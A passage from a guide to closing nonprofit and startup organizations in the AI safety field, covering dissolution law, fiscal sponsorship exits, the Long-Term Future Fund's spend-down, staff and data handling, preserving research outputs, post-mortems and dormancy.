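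The company pays its franchise tax, a yearly charge for being a Delaware corporation, and files a certificate of dissolution. Nolo, a legal publisher, gives the standard filing fee in 2023 as $204. The company must pay creditors before stockholders. If there isn't enough money, creditors of equal rank share what is available in proportion to their claims. With $30,000 left and equal-ranking claims of $40,000 and $20,000, they would receive $20,000 and $10,000. An investor with a SAFE has no shares yet, so normally can't vote, but the agreement may give them a right to leftover money before the founders.

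A cautious company can write to known creditors, advertise for others in newspapers and give them at least 60 days to claim. Creditors who receive the notice and miss the deadline lose their claims. A company that skips this procedure must provide for claims likely to appear within ten years. These are usually hard to estimate, but probably easy for a small software company with few customers. Either way, the dissolved company continues for three years to settle its affairs and deal with lawsuits, though it can't carry on its old business.

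The leaders of a fiscally sponsored project don't control its leftover money. Under the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Guidelines for Comprehensive Fiscal Sponsorship*, the sponsor transfers the assets to a successor charity or chooses another use that fits their purpose, consulting the original donors where appropriate. The sponsor normally also owns the project's copyrights and contact lists, so founders who want to publish or reuse their code may need its permission.

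The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* recommends a written exit agreement. The sponsor should check that the recipient is still a charity in good standing and agree on who will pay any unknown debts. It may hold back some money, for example for three months, to cover late bills. Some sponsors won't make an exit grant if the new organization lacks 501(c)(3) status or the donors intended the money for something else. The Astera Institute's *Explore fiscal sponsorship* notes that the project's leaders may then have to spend what remains before they leave.

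A sponsor can also run out of money. The Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *A Board's Guide to Fiscal Sponsorship* describes a sponsoring council that had $308 in its checking account in late 2017 when a project asked to leave with its $24,243. The council had been spending restricted funds. Project leaders can reduce this risk by asking for regular balance statements and reading the sponsor's audited accounts.

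### The Long-Term Future Fund's last $3.7 million

The LTFF was a fund within a larger charity, so its managers had no legal entity to dissolve when they closed it in 2026. They still had to decide what to do with about $3.7 million, a queue of applicants and a well-known name.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, gave his reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* and warned that the other managers might not share all of them. Few funders supported AI safety in 2017, but several now make large numbers of grants. Parikh thought the field needed people who could spot neglected ideas and act on them quickly more than it needed extra hours spent evaluating applications. He thought full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do this because they spend little time building organizations or doing technical work. The managers also had other projects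 that seemed more valuable to them, such as Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons.

His last reason concerned the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Some of the grants he most wanted to make were legally complicated for the Centre or put its reputation at risk. To suit the Centre, he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider. He thought its caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

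These are good reasons for the managers to leave, but they don't by themselves explain why the fund had to close, since EA Funds was setting up a full-time team to do much the same work. Parikh said donors had trusted particular people to spend their money. He also thought the fund's record mostly reflected those people's judgement, so a new team using the old name would start with a reputation it hadn't earned.

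The outgoing managers therefore kept control of most of the money. They would grant up to three-quarters of it, about $2.8 million, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin, who heads the new Transformative AI Fund, could recommend projects, but the LTFF's managers would make the final choices. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, would pay for the new fund's first grants, so it could start building a record before it had raised much money.

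The LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. At that size, $2.8 million would pay for about 65 more. Parikh expected to spend it without lowering the funding bar much. That would have been harder if the managers had tried to give away the whole balance quickly by themselves. Refunds would have respected donors' wishes most directly, but after nine years of gifts and grants, it would have been hard to tell whose money remained.

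Applicants didn't have to start again. The managers sent Lightcone Commons almost all the applications whose applicants had agreed to sharing, and Lightcone emailed those applicants to tell them. The managers also kept considering live applications for direct grants and promised everyone an answer. They would tell applicants when they passed an application to the new fund. AI Safety Support's founder had wanted this sort of information from the same fund three years earlier.

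The LTFF's name was the easiest thing to retire, but the new fund is still compared with the LTFF. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund*, a page for donors, calls it a successor but notes that it has a different team, which Giving What We Can hasn't yet evaluated. Parikh wanted donors to notice that the team had changed.

The plan's weak point is a conflict of interest. Habryka was an LTFF manager and also runs Lightcone Commons, which would handle much of the money. Lightcone agreed to waive its 3% platform fee and 2% evaluator fee, worth up to $140,000 if the full $2.8 million went through the platform. A commenter welcomed the waiver but said favouritism was the bigger risk, because in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter was right, and the waiver does not reduce that risk. The managers could do more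 by publishing their connections to each recipient and leaving those decisions to someone else. The IRS requires a similar disclosure from a closing charity, which must report links between its own leaders and the recipient.

### Staff, users and personal data

Employees need to know when their pay and any health insurance will stop, whether they will be paid for unused holiday, and who will give references after the organization closes. Whoever keeps the accounts should stay until near the end, because they may be the only person who can explain an old invoice.

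Foreign staff whose visas depend on their jobs may have only weeks after employment ends to find another sponsor or leave the country. Keeping them employed through a two-month notice period will generally give them more time than ending their jobs at once and paying the same sum. The organization should pay for immigration advice before it sets their last day.

If another charity takes over a programme in the UK, employees may have a right to move with it under rules known as TUPE. The Charity Commission's *How to transfer charity assets to another charity* recommends that trustees get professional advice about this and about pensions. Staff who depend on their wages need more than an informal promise that the new host will probably hire everyone.

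The more people rely on a service, the more notice they need. A final issue is enough notice for a newsletter reader, but someone halfway through a course of AI Safety Support's health coaching would need time to find another coach. Before its staff left, an organization like Arkose could ask the people it was still following up with whether they wanted an introduction to one of its advisers.

A closing organization needs to decide what to do with personal data before anyone clears out the shared drive. An AI safety group may hold rejected applications, notes of private calls and details of people's health or immigration status. Some of the people in these records will later compete for jobs in the same small field. Out of caution about privacy, Arkose's staff withheld individual success stories that might have helped their reputation.

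Connected Voice's *Closing a registered charity*, a British checklist, recommends wiping hard drives and closing the website and all email accounts. Wiping protects private files, but doing it too early could destroy financial accounts that the trustees must keep for six years. Before the wipe, one former trustee should take charge of the legal records, and the staff should delete personal files that nobody needs or has a right to keep. The LTFF shares applications only with permission, and that rule works equally well for a mailing list or an applicant database.

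Public data can also mislead people when it goes out of date. According to *Arkose is Closing*, Arkose's researcher directory includes whether professors are looking for doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Once the directory is updated less often, a student could waste an application on a position that is no longer open. Showing when each entry was last checked would reduce the harm and take almost no work.

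### Code, documents and a public account

Research outputs lose much of their value if nobody can find or legally reuse them. Software needs a licence that permits reuse, and a dataset needs a description of how it was made. Papers are best kept in a repository that doesn't depend on the organization's website. The $2,000 for hosting in the closing budget would pay for a website and domain at $40 a month for just over four years, about as long as QURI has promised to keep its tools running. If a domain registration lapses, a stranger can buy the address and put anything there, so renewing the registration several years in advance is worthwhile.

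Staff also have to choose what to finish. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the Center for AI Policy's last newsletter, Kraus describes staff completing projects in their final normal week. One employee finished estimating what the Center's model bill would cost the government and companies, and another published an article on how AI companies should evaluate their models. Kraus also hoped to continue similar writing in a personal capacity. A closing organization can easily allow this, provided that readers know who is now responsible for the work.

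A successor needs internal material such as budgets, failed grant applications and lists of useful contacts. Williams compiled a package of this material for anyone trying to rebuild the Center. Arkose's staff instead invited people planning similar outreach to get in touch. This is quicker to arrange, but it depends on someone remembering the details years later. A package has to leave out confidential information, such as the names of congressional offices that accepted the Center's edits.

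| Organization or project | What stayed available | What a successor could use | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices | The team, which went on to other work | The team's written reasoning and costs | Internal messages from before the closure |
| AISafety.com (startup) | The company and its name, later used for a directory | Elverlin's account of the failed sale and tests | Post within about a month |
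| Center for AI Policy | Corporation, website and a little policy work | Package of internal documents | Last newsletter, Green-Lowe's series and Williams's post-mortem |
| Arkose | Lists of papers, opportunities and researchers | Offer of advice from staff | Short closing post with figures |
| Coordinal Research | Company, code and cloud credits | Mehta's account of the tests and fundraising | Long post by the last founder |
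| AI Safety Support | Charity that supports other projects | Informal help from its former head's new project | Announcement and replies to comments |
| QURI | Three tools, with hosting and security fixes | Software that outsiders can improve | Post on the move to maintenance mode |

None of these organizations handled every part of a wind-down well, and several didn't need to. Coordinal had no staff to lay off, and the members of Lightcone's office mainly needed another place to work. The Center did the most to help a successor, partly because two former staff members were willing to keep writing after the funding ran out.

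A closing organization has trouble finding time to write a good post-mortem. Two weeks of one employee's work would cost about $4,000 in the example budget, which the contingency could cover if nothing else went wrong. Otherwise a tired founder has to write it unpaid, while looking for a job and perhaps hoping for another grant from the funders it describes. Funders could help by paying a fixed sum on publication, as long as they have no say over the content.

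The writer should compile a dated record of bank balances, grant applications and major decisions before trying to explain them. Memories change, and a founder who knows the outcome may make early warnings look clearer than they were. Lightcone's post is useful because it reprints what Habryka and Pace told colleagues before the offices closed. Former colleagues should get to read a draft and add their disagreements. If they refuse to let the writer discuss a dispute, the post can say that a disagreement contributed to the closure and leave out the details.

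It also helps to publish a short notice for staff and users at once, with dates and contacts, and a separate explanation, which can wait a few months. Two years after his post-mortem, RAISE's founder identified what he considered his biggest mistake and added it in a note at the top of the old post.

### Dormancy or dissolution

Dormancy makes sense when the legal entity itself has value, for example because it holds a tax exemption, an investment agreement or credits that are hard to transfer. Coordinal's founder kept his company partly for such reasons. The Center for AI Policy kept its corporation while it looked for money to restart, and could avoid going through the IRS again if it succeeded.

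Keeping a dormant company also has drawbacks. Suppose it costs $1,000 a year in fees and accounting, and setting up a new one would cost $6,000. If the company has nothing else of value, keeping it for three years is worth the expense only if the chance of restarting in that time is more than 50%. A burned-out founder may also find it hard to move on while still receiving tax notices and filing reminders.

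A tax-exempt group that has to file yearly returns automatically loses its exemption if it misses three years in a row. A Delaware court can revoke the charter of a company that doesn't use it, but the attorney general has to bring the case and can't do so until two years after incorporation. Inactivity itself can be a problem for a 501(c)(3), which has to operate for a charitable purpose.

Letting the state strike off a neglected corporation isn't a reliable way to dissolve it. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202405011* (2024) concerns a charity that had filed a final return and given its remaining assets to another charity, but relied on the state's administrative action and refused to file articles of dissolution. The IRS decided that the corporation still existed and revoked its tax exemption because it had no charitable activities and planned none.

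A board that chooses dormancy should therefore name the person who will file the returns, keep enough money for the fees, and set a date to restart or dissolve. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202625026* (2026) concerns a charity that had apparently gone dormant without such a plan. Letters to the charity came back undelivered, and its phone numbers no longer worked. Some of the officers the IRS reached said they were no longer involved, and others thought the organization had already dissolved.
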